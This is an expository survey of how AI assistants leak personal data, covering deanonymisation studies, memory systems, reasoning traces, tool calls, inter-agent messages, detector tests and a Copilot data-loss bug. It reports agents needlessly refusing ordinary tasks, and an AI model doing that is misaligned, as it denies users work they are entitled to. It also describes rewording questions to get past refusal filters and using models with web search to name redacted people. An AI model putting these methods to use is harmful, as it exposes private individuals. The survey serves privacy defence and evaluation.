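Statistical databases can also add carefully chosen random noise to each true answer, as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* describes (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017). A count of 212 patients may come out as 209, which is close enough for most research. Noise works badly for a chatbot's facts, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless and a slightly wrong diagnosis may be worse than none.

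A filter could instead refuse some harmless questions at random. Suppose again that 10% of absences are medical and that the filter catches all of them.

| Harmless answers refused at random | Chance that a refusal means a medical reason |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

If the filter also refuses one harmless answer in ten, a colleague can conclude roughly half as much from a blocked answer, which is a reasonable trade-off. Refusing a much larger share would withhold many harmless answers.

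However, random refusals do not provide differential privacy. The assistant might reply "She is on a training course" when that is true, but never when she is in hospital, so the inequality fails again. To satisfy it, the assistant would have to give that reply falsely some of the time, or never give it.

Repetition weakens the protection further. Dwork notes that if a system adds fresh noise to every answer, the noise averages out when somebody repeats the question. Similarly, a filter that makes a new random decision each time and refuses half of all harmless questions would refuse the same harmless question ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The developer could store each decision and reuse it, but Dwork explains that software cannot always recognise when differently worded questions mean the same thing. A chatbot user could therefore sometimes get a new decision by rewording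 the question, which takes a few seconds.

### Recent measurements

Few measurements from 2025 and 2026 seem to cover what refusals reveal. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) noticed in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that one model's refusals could show that a piece of text matched a secret, but they left open how much this could reveal.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) found that yes-or-no questions can expose protected details even when the replies contain no identifiers. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions affected its answers to an unrelated request. The effect was enough to tell which of four possible PINs was present, or that there was none, with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling these five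 known cases apart is far easier than finding one PIN among 10,000, but a filter that searched the answers for the PIN would usually have found nothing to block.

A company could test fairly cheaply whether its own filter's refusals reveal sensitive facts. Testers would write pairs of invented records that differ only in the sensitive fact, such as a hospital appointment in one and a training course in the other. They would then ask the same questions about both and compare the refusal rates. Equal rates would mean that a refusal reveals nothing about that fact. If the filter refused 95% of the questions about the hospital records and 2% of those about the training records, a refusal would multiply the odds of a hospital appointment rather than a training course by 47.5.

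## Identifying people by inference and by combining answers

Quasi-identifiers can identify someone even in a reply with no name, address or number, especially if the reader can search the web.

### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose an assistant describes someone in a city of a million people by writing, "The complaint came from a heating engineer in their sixties who lives in Northgate." One resident in 2,000 is a heating engineer, one in ten is in their sixties, and one in 25 lives in Northgate.

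| Detail added | Share of residents | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Heating engineer | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| In their sixties | 1 in 10 | 50 |
| Lives in Northgate | 1 in 25 | 2 |

Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the details are independent, so that heating engineers are as likely as anyone else to be in their sixties or live in Northgate. In general, the number of people who fit is

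*N* × P(job) × P(age | job) × P(district | job and age),

where *N* is the population and each share after the first covers only the people who already fit. If Northgate is full of workshops and one in five of the older engineers lives there, ten people fit. If it is an expensive district where only one in 250 of them lives, the expected number is 0.2, and an engineer in their sixties who does live there is probably the only one. A filter therefore can't give "Northgate" a fixed privacy score, because how much it reveals depends on the job mentioned next to it.

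The complaint came from a real person, and on average about two of the other 999,999 residents would also fit the description. The chance that no one else fits it is about exp(−2), or 14%. Adding a detail that only one person in 20 shares would reduce the expected number of others to 0.1 and raise that chance to about 90%.

Research on this problem largely goes back to Latanya Sweeney, who estimated in 2000 that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows how the figure can be so high. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and gender. About 87% of people in a postal code with 8,000 residents would then have a combination that no other resident shares, as would about half the people in a town of 40,000. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites Sweeney for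 a similar figure of half the population when the place is less specific than a postal code.

Sweeney also proposed a remedy, k-anonymity, which allows a table to be released only if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, note that such methods were designed for structured databases. A chatbot's reply has no columns to check, and text can contain almost any detail about a person.

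### Inferring details that nobody stated

Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer eight attributes, including age, location, income and occupation, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In their opening example, someone complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels for 85.5% of the attributes, from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers had no confirmed facts about the users, so they made the labels themselves, which took about 112 hours. The score therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could also use search engines for the harder cases.

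They then masked the comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which removed places, organisations, dates, ages and other items. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Masking worked best on details that people had stated openly, because a detector can recognise the word "Melbourne" but would not flag a traffic manoeuvre that hints at the city. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the details that the researchers found easiest to label, but by only 8 for the hardest.

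### From attributes to names

Researchers have since tested whether models newer than GPT-4 can find a person's name. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, 24 mentioned published work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to match six of those 24 interviews to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the scientist. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

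Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic thereby answered the question of consent, but also conceded that nobody should rely on this kind of redaction for anonymity.

Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists from the same interviews, but could only judge the matches by hand. For a firmer test, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and had a language model search the web for the person. The model named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. The researchers caution that these users are easier to identify than most, since people who publish their names may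 not be trying to stay anonymous.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided the problem of unconfirmed matches by starting from known people. They collected public information about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, then had a language model write a fictional interview with each person. They removed direct identifiers and tested 15 model configurations.

| | Text | People | Matched correctly |
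|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Redacted interviews with scientists | 24 | 6 (25%), to a publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | Redacted interviews with scientists | 33 | 9 (27%), judged by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | Summaries of forum posts | 338 | 226 (67%) |
| Wen and Li | Synthetic interviews based on real people | 822 | 47–48%, for each of the five best configurations |

Turning off web search would not stop models from identifying people. With search off, three open models in Wen and Li's test still named 15 to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training.

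These success rates do not apply to the general population, because everyone in Wen and Li's test had public web pages. They also do not apply directly to chatbot replies. Each synthetic interview contains about 800 words of answers, all about one person's work. A single reply usually contains far fewer clues, though a long conversation can contain as many.

### Removing the name and leaving the description

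Wen and Li also tested Presidio on 143 of the interviews that at least one model had identified. On average, 12 model configurations named 75.1% of the people before masking and 62.0% after. The open model Kimi K3 still named 85.3% after masking. Wen and Li report the same figure for the share of people named by at least one configuration. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the revealing passages described a job, a project or a period of years in ordinary words.

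In a more promising method, Wen and Li trained a small language model to mark the passages that earlier identification attempts had relied on. Removing those passages changed 2.64% of the characters and reduced the average success rate of identification to 35.1%. Replacing details with false ones reduced it to a similar 34.2%, but some models attributed the resulting contradictions to transcription errors. Either method can make the text unfit for its intended use, and Wen and Li did not measure how useful the edited interviews remained.

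Rewriting a prompt does not always hide who wrote it. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined whether a company that runs a language model could recognise who had written anonymous prompts, and found that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect.

When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell to 21.6%. But 58% of the replies that withheld the name still described the person in detail, including one that described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions who held an unusual type of lectureship. An output filter that replaced the name with a label would produce much the same reply, and the reader could paste the description into a search engine.

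Models can also connect people's records when nobody has asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two tables of ten records, one of which was anonymised. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. A detector may find no name in a reply that links an anonymous review to a customer number.

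A privacy instruction reduced Claude's linking rate from 77% to 7%, while task success fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked for a particular customer's record, the same instruction cut linking from 98% to 3%, but task success fell from 99% to 45%.

### A secret spread over several conversations

An assistant with long-term memory can combine details that a user mentioned weeks apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the code used to book it, and in a third the user comes across a directory entry that links the code to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single session reveals that the user is having counselling, but together they reveal this, as well as where and when. If the user later asks for a packing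 list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling even though the list does not require it.

The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 synthetic cases on subjects such as health, debt and immigration. Each case spreads clues to a user's link with a sensitive service over four or five sessions. Three language models checked every case. None could establish that link from any single session, and at least two had to recover the whole secret from all the sessions together.

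Yang and colleagues then tested six memory systems. Each read the sessions in order, stored its own notes and retrieved up to five of them for a later task. For every system, the same small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered each task three times, with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

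| | All three facts reached the model | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 14.6% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Full history of every session | 100% | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| No history | 0% | 0% | 12.8% |

The memory systems led to fewer disclosures than the full history, partly because they lost information. LangMem's notes lacked at least one of the three facts about 40% of the time. Lost facts cannot explain the result for MemGPT, which always supplied all three and still led to half as many disclosures as the full history.

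Disclosure also depends on the connections between facts. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and code prefixes that linked one record to another, then compared the 207 cases in which all three facts (the service, the place and the date) were still visible. Disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem. A detector that looked for the three facts would have found all of them before and after the change.

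Memory systems also caused some disclosures. Depending on the system, between one and 15 cases counted as disclosures when the model worked from stored notes but not when it had the full history.

### Filtering when the permitted details are known

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues test a much stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as an output filter on the same answers. For each task, they told it the recipient, the purpose and what the recipient was entitled to know, and gave it lists of the types of detail that were necessary, inappropriate or disputed. They did not give it the secret itself. The filter could leave an answer unchanged, delete exact passages or, if nothing useful would remain, replace the answer with a refusal.

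The number of answers that disclosed the complete secret fell from 546 to five across the six memory systems, and from 198 to zero with the full history.

| Average over six memory systems | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, 204 tasks that require particular content | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Refusals, same 204 tasks | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Completion, 84 tasks that also forbid unrelated personal details | 21.4% | 54.8% |

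The small fall in completion on the 204 content tasks could be due to chance. The large rise on the other 84 is real, but it results partly from how completion is defined. An answer to one of those tasks counts as complete only if it leaves out unrelated personal details, which the filter removes.

The 99% figure covers only complete disclosures. An answer that named the clinic where the user was attending counselling but omitted the date would not count, although most people would consider the secret revealed. Yang and colleagues do not report how many partial disclosures remained after filtering. They also gave the filter all 24 answers to each task in one batch. They told it to judge each answer separately, but a filter in a real product would not have the other 23 for comparison.

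The low completion rates make it harder to judge how much filtering would reduce an assistant's usefulness in practice. Before filtering, the assistant completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any memory system, and only 61 of the 546 answers that disclosed private information completed their tasks. Deleting a passage from an answer that has already failed does little further harm. Filtering would do more harm to a better assistant's answers, because the private detail and the useful one might be in the same sentence. The cases are also synthetic, and Yang and colleagues have not yet systematically checked the language models' scoring of the answers against human judgements.

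Even so, filtering the answer looks better than masking the notes. When Yang and colleagues removed personal values from A-Mem's records, complete disclosures disappeared, but overall task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%.

The hardest part of using such a filter would be writing the statement of what the recipient may know. In the experiment, the researchers wrote one for every task. A real user just asks for a message to the letting office about changing a payment date. A person or program must then decide that the office may receive the new date but may not learn that the payment is part of a debt repayment plan. For a routine task, a company could list the permitted details in advance and have the filter remove everything else. This works even if nobody has noticed the secret, because the filter needs only the list of what is allowed.

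Open-ended requests have no such list. If a user asks the assistant to tell their sister how the month has gone, the right content depends on the siblings' relationship and on what the sister already knows. A language model could use contextual integrity to draft the permitted scope, but it would sometimes get it wrong, and the 99% figure doesn't include those errors. The user can't solve the problem by marking secrets as they come up, because the booking code didn't seem like a secret when the user mentioned it.

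### Why replies that pass one by one can fail together

Suppose a filter in the city of a million blocks any reply that narrows the possible people to fewer than 400. Over a week, a user learns from three replies that the person who complained is a heating engineer, is in their sixties and lives in Northgate. The filter allows all three replies because they individually leave 500, 100,000 and 40,000 people, but the user can combine them to narrow the possibilities to about two.

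A stricter limit on each reply only delays identification. If each reply halves the number of people who fit, 20 replies reduce a million people to about one. A limit on single replies cannot cap what a long conversation reveals unless it blocks every reply that narrows the group.

Lermen and colleagues measured this kind of accumulation using film discussions on Reddit. They divided each user's posts between two sets of forums and tried to match the two halves among 9,781 users. Users who mentioned more films were easier to match, because a list of ten can be nearly unique. With the method set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

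A model can also identify people from conversations with the names removed. Ko and colleagues gave a model 30 ChatGPT conversations in which they had masked names, email addresses and file paths. The model correctly named one member of the researchers' own group by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events. The other conversations mostly supported only a broad description, so this single success is weak evidence of how often identification would happen elsewhere.

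An assistant's replies can also lead users to reveal more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, in 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its notes, 38.1% of its replies repeated or assumed something from an earlier session. A reply might begin "Since you work nights", and the user would confirm it or add a detail. By the later sessions, a model could infer more about the users from this assistant's records than from those of an assistant that had not consulted its notes.

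Filtering what the users said reduced how much a model could infer about them, but strict filtering lost most of the benefit of memory. Instructing the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes worked better. It reduced what a model could infer to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. An output filter could try to enforce the same rule, but it would have to recognise assumptions as well as statements. For example, "Here are some recipes for after a late shift" contains no personal detail in the usual sense, but it assumes that the user works late shifts.

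Users could not easily protect themselves by staying silent. People in the simulation declined to discuss sensitive facts more often than ordinary ones, so when a user declined to discuss health insurance, the model was more likely to infer that the user had none.

### What tracking a conversation would require

To limit what several replies reveal together, a filter would need to keep a record of every detail disclosed about each person and recognise when "the engineer", "she" and "the woman who complained" refer to the same person. Google's Model Armor could not do this because it keeps no conversation history.

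The filter would then have to estimate how many people fit the details given so far. Suppose it must keep that number at 20 or more. The job and age band leave 50 people, and adding Northgate would leave two, so the filter might replace "Northgate" with "north of the river", where half the city lives, leaving 25. Almost any further detail would bring the number below 20, so the filter would have to withhold or generalise nearly every later answer about this person.

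The estimate would often be poor. Census tables may show how many people of each age live in a district, but there is no such table for research topic, favourite films and type of lectureship combined. The answer also changes over time. Li notes that some of the redacted interviews may become identifiable when the scientists publish the work they described.

Differential privacy offers the running total such a filter needs. Each answer has a value, ε, that limits the privacy loss it can cause, and the sum of these values limits the loss from the whole series. But a chatbot usually states facts exactly, and an exact statement of somebody's occupation has no finite ε.

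It is also unclear whose questions the filter should count. If it tracks each account separately, two colleagues can ask different questions and combine the answers. If it pools all users, one person's questions may cause another person to be refused, and that refusal would reveal that someone else had been asking. The record of questions and answers would also be a privacy risk, since it would gather in one place the details that the filter was trying to keep apart.

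A company protecting its own staff has an easier problem because it can count the people who fit a description in its personnel records, as the heating company could do exactly. But if the company employs 40 engineers and four are in their sixties, a rule that at least five people must match would prevent even the first reply from saying that an engineer is in their sixties.

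## Leaks through reasoning traces, tool calls and memory

An assistant can disclose personal information before it starts writing its final answer. Many assistants now search the web, operate other software, store notes and exchange messages with other assistants while they work on a request. A filter on the final answer does not check the text they write during these steps.

### One request, step by step

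Suppose a customer asks the heating company's assistant to move Thursday's boiler repair to the earliest possible time. The company's calendar shows that Maria Lopez has an appointment at St Anne's Hospital until 11. The assistant then produces these texts.

| Step | Text | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Maria Lopez is at St Anne's Hospital until 11, so she could arrive at 11:30." | The customer, if the website displays reasoning |
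| Web search | "Driving time from St Anne's Hospital to 14 Mill Lane" | The search company |
| Call to the booking tool | "11:30, engineer coming from hospital" | Everyone who uses the booking system |
| Note in memory | "Maria Lopez is in hospital on Thursday mornings." | Later users, if the assistant repeats it |
| Message to a supplier's agent | "Please deliver the pump after 11, as Maria Lopez is in hospital until then." | The supplier |
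| Log | All of the above | The company's technical staff |
| Final answer | "Your engineer can come at 11:30 on Thursday." | The customer |

An output filter would rightly pass the final answer. By then the supplier knows that Maria Lopez is in hospital, and the search company has a query that links the hospital to the customer's address. The query contains no name, so a detector that looked only for names would pass it too. The model has also wrongly recorded a single appointment as weekly in the memory note.

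### Private details in reasoning traces

People may see a model's reasoning traces even if its developers assume nobody will read them. Otroshi Shahreza points out that interfaces may display traces, logs may keep them, and some services feed them back into the next turn of a conversation.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning traces contain private information. They rebuilt the AirGapAgent test with 20 invented users and asked models whether to share a particular detail for a given task. The instructions told the models to write placeholders instead of real values while reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or less, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 5.4%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one private detail.

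The researchers read 100 of the leaking traces to find out why. In about three-quarters of them, the model had restated the personal detail it was reasoning about. For example, when deciding whether a restaurant needed the user's age, it began by writing down the age.

When Green's team made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.9 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by 12.4 points. A company that measured only the answers would conclude that longer reasoning had improved privacy.

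On average, 5.6% of answers also contained text that looked like reasoning, and for one small model the figure was 26.4%. An output filter can at least catch leaks in this text, because it is part of the answer.

Otroshi Shahreza found in November 2026 that newer open models also leak personal information in their reasoning traces. The models had instructions to protect other people's records, and most test requests tried to obtain them. In 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the trace but not in the answer. With reasoning, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers containing a leak fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies had a leak in the answer or the trace.

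Ordinary requests should cause fewer leaks than these did, but they still cause some. One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records into it. A filter that searched for the original wording would miss these translations.

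### Asking a model to show its steps

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested what happens when a user asks a model to show its reasoning. They gave six models an invented personal detail, presented as the user's own, and then asked for it back. They used a plain request and one that told the model to think step by step, recall the conversation and return its steps with a final answer. They ran each version 100 times for each of 11 types of information and counted a leak if the exact detail appeared anywhere in the reply.

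| Average leakage over 11 types | Plain request | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 99% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37% | 77% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 64% |

Mean leakage rose from 52.3% in plain trials to 86.3% in step-by-step trials. In one extreme case, Llama 3.3 repeated an email address in one of 100 plain trials and in all 100 step-by-step trials. Models repeated credit card numbers least often, but still did so in 41.8% of the step-by-step trials.

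These figures do not measure how often real assistants expose people's personal information. The paper describes an assistant with a policy against restating personal information, but its published prompts contain no such rule. Without that rule, a model that repeats a user's own email address on request has done what the user asked. The step-by-step prompt also required a final answer in a fixed field, so its wording may explain part of the increase. Because the paper counted a leak wherever it appeared, the results do not show how many leaks a filter on the final answer would have missed.

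The test, which used synthetic details in English, could also miss leaks because it counted only verbatim repetition. A model that wrote "born in the spring of 1962" instead of the full date would have passed.

A second experiment limited how long five of the models could reason. Across four of them, leakage rose from 48% with no reasoning to 72% with a limit of 138 tokens, then stayed near that level up to 1,035 tokens. The exception was o3, whose leakage rose from 2% to 57%, but its replies often broke off early at the shorter limits. For most of these models, shortening the reasoning would reduce leakage much less than turning it off.

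### Four detectors on the same replies

The Munich researchers then ran four kinds of detector on the step-by-step replies. The first used simple patterns, such as an @ sign for an email address. The second was a small classifier that scored the words and word pairs in a reply. The third was GLiNER2, and the fourth was a language model used as a judge. DeepSeek-R1's replies were the hardest for the detectors overall. The table shows how many leaks each detector caught in those replies, with Claude Opus as the judge.

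| | Leaks | Patterns | Word classifier | GLiNER2 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 89 | 89 | 33 | 89 | 37 |
| Name | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Phone number | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Social Security number | 50 | 13 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All 11 types | 847 | 282 | 172 | 828 | 516 |

The patterns caught every email address. They caught no names because there was no pattern for names, and they missed most Social Security numbers, perhaps because the pattern for those required hyphens.

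GLiNER2 had by far the highest recall, at 98%, but its F1 scores imply that it also flagged almost all of the 253 replies that contained no leak. For phone numbers, it flagged all 100 replies, although only 50 contained a number. Blocking every DeepSeek-R1 reply would have given slightly better recall without a detector. The paper's summary lists GLiNER2's recall on this model as 0.489, half the value in the detailed results, and doesn't explain the difference. The paper's conclusion that such detectors offer the best protection for the most sensitive numbers therefore rests on weak evidence.

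The patterns and the Claude judge have nearly opposite strengths. Together they would have caught at least 736 of the 847 leaks, or 87%, and the patterns' F1 scores imply that the patterns raised no false alarms. This supports the researchers' advice to combine methods. But the judge's performance depended heavily on the model it was checking. It caught all 1,094 leaks in Mixtral's replies and all but four of the 1,090 in Llama's, so a company that tested it only on those models would not have found out that it did worse on DeepSeek-R1. A smaller judge, o4-mini, caught fewer than half of the leaks in Mixtral's replies.

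A filter in a product has a harder task than these detectors did, because it has to look for every type of information at once. The researchers told GLiNER2 and the judges which type to look for in each reply.

### Posts, forms and searches

When an assistant operating a website presses "submit", it discloses any personal information in the text it entered. A filter has to check that text before the browser sends it, because the assistant's final answer may be only "Done".

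*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on private copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented chat, email thread or note that contained the facts the agent needed along with private details it didn't need. In one example, the agent only had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment, but its comment also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. A language model checked every action, including text the agent typed into forms, for private details.

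The researchers then added a privacy instruction with worked examples.

| | Tasks with a leak, before | After | Tasks completed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

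The instruction helped most with long pieces of writing. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 forum-post tasks before the instruction was added, and in 18 afterwards. The instruction didn't reduce leaks in GitLab comments, which went from 10 of 20 tasks to 11. In some of the lost tasks, the model refused needlessly, such as by declining to comment on a post at all.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried two filters. One used GPT-4o to remove unnecessary details from the user's data before the agent started, and the other used a model to check the final output. They judged neither satisfactory and chose the instruction as their main defence.

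These models date from 2024 or earlier and all failed more than half of the tasks, so a modern agent would behave differently. But the trade-off remains. *GapLeak* (2026) found that instructing web agents to use only necessary data reduced disclosure only partly and lowered their task success.

### Messages between agents

Companies sometimes split a job between several agents, with one planning the work and others carrying out parts of it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task came with a store of sensitive facts, typically 29, of which experts had judged about three necessary for the task. The tests covered five models and produced 4,979 usable runs. A run counted as a leak if an unnecessary fact appeared in the channel being checked.

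Facts leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7%, and into messages between the agents in 68.8%.

| | Leak in final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output but internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
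| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

In 2,076 runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. That is 41.7% of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues sometimes call it a share of violations. Among the runs with a leak anywhere, about three in five had a clean final output. These hidden leaks were most frequent in healthcare tasks, at 62.4% of runs, and least frequent in corporate tasks, at 24.6%.

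A single agent doing the same tasks leaked in 43.2% of its final outputs, compared with 27.2% for the pairs. A company that checked only final outputs would have concluded that two agents were safer than one. El Yagoubi's team suggests that the pairs' more structured instructions may have made their final outputs shorter.

Half of the tasks included an attack, but attacks explain little of the internal leakage, since messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without one. A separate, smaller test of four popular software frameworks, also without attacks, found message leakage of 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the gap to attacks in the main test, but that cannot be right, because the 69.3% also comes from runs without attacks. A different choice of tasks is a likelier cause, which would mean that no single leakage rate applies to agents in general.

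In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents also passed unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Logs leaked more often because they also recorded reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, data leaked through a tool call in 74% of tasks and through a log in 85%.

Few of these leaks would have triggered a detector that looks for fixed formats. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute 82% of the leaks they detected to rewording, for example when an agent replaced a diagnosis code with a remark that the patient was being treated for diabetes.

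All five models date from 2024. *Loose Lips* (2026) suggests that better agents will not necessarily leak less. In its simulated conversations between agents, models that completed more of the task also tended to leak more. The Llama models leaked the least and completed the least of the task.

### When an internal message does harm

Hospitals need to pass diagnoses from one program to another to treat patients. Whether a message between two agents is a leak in the ordinary sense depends on who can read it and how long it is kept.

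El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a policy violation, in which an agent shares more than the task needs; a higher risk that the extra copy could leak later; and a breach, in which an unauthorised person receives the information. Their benchmark mainly measures policy violations. They defend this choice by pointing to data-protection law, which requires companies to limit even internal use of personal data to what is necessary, so a company can violate the GDPR even if no outsider sees the data.

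Part of the 60% rise in total exposure that the paper found with two agents comes from measuring more channels. A single agent also receives all 29 facts, but the benchmark does not check its internal text, so those facts count only if they reach the output. Splitting the work between two agents turns some of that text into messages, which do count. If both agents run on the same server, use the same model and delete their messages afterwards, the split may not give anyone new access to the facts. One passage in the paper also treats all sensitive facts in internal messages as unauthorised, including those the task requires. If the scoring followed that rule, the 68.8% includes some legitimate sharing.

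A more practical test is whether a step gives information to someone who lacked it, or keeps it longer than the task requires. In the boiler example, the message to the supplier and a trace on the customer's screen clearly fail. The calendar lookup passes, because the company already had the appointment on record and needed to know when Maria Lopez was free. The booking note also fails, though less obviously, because every colleague who opens Thursday's schedule will learn where she was.

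The risk from memory and logs depends mostly on how long a company keeps them. The note about Thursdays may go unread this week but could enter an unrelated conversation months later, and the MemJoin tests showed how a model can combine such notes. A log that technical staff delete after a week poses much less risk than one that the company keeps for years and sends to an outside monitoring service.

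### A data-loss rule that failed

Workplaces often protect documents with data-loss rules, which stop software from processing or sharing anything labelled "confidential". Such a rule needs no detector if somebody has already labelled the text, but it still depends on software to enforce it.

In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot Chat, the assistant in its office software, had summarised confidential emails despite data loss prevention (DLP) rules. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that the fault was discovered on January 21. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the assistant read messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders but not their inboxes. A sent message usually includes the earlier emails in the conversation, so the summaries probably included other people's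 words too.

TahawulTech reported that the notice also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England, which blamed a "code issue". The health service said the fault had not exposed patient information.

Microsoft released a fix and said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to DIGIT. If so, the fault broke employers' policies without exposing the emails to anyone new. That is less serious than a public leak, but it can still do harm. For example, if a law firm had promised a client that no AI system would process the client's letters, Copilot would have broken that promise by processing them.

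An output filter would have been a poor safeguard, because a confidential email about a planned redundancy may contain no phone number or address, and the summary went to the person who had written the email. A notice from Microsoft describes a standard message that Copilot shows when a data-loss rule blocks a prompt, file or email. If the rule fails, no message appears, so the user can't tell the failure from a case where there was nothing to block.

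### What a filter at each channel costs

A filter on the final output does not stop leaks through other channels, such as reasoning traces, tool calls and memory. In one test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, an output filter cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. A company therefore needs a check at each channel it wants to protect.

| Channel | What a filter can do | Main cost |
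|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Hide it from users, or mask details before the model answers | Users cannot check the reasoning, or the answers get worse |
| Search or tool call | Allow only listed fields, and check any free text before sending it | A blocked call can stop the task |
| Memory | Mask or reject a note, or delete it after a set time | The assistant forgets useful facts |
| Message to another agent | Remove what the recipient does not need | The agents may fail to coordinate |
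| Log | Mask details before writing them, and limit access | Staff find faults harder to trace |

To test masking, Green and colleagues paused each model after its reasoning, replaced the private details in the trace with placeholders, and let it write the answer. The proportion of appropriate details that the models disclosed fell by 8.1 percentage points on average, while the answers' privacy score rose by only 3.1 points. DeepSeek-R1's answers became no more private, because it took personal details from the prompt rather than from its own trace. Masking therefore makes sense mainly when someone else can read the trace, since it makes answers less useful and, on average, only slightly more private.

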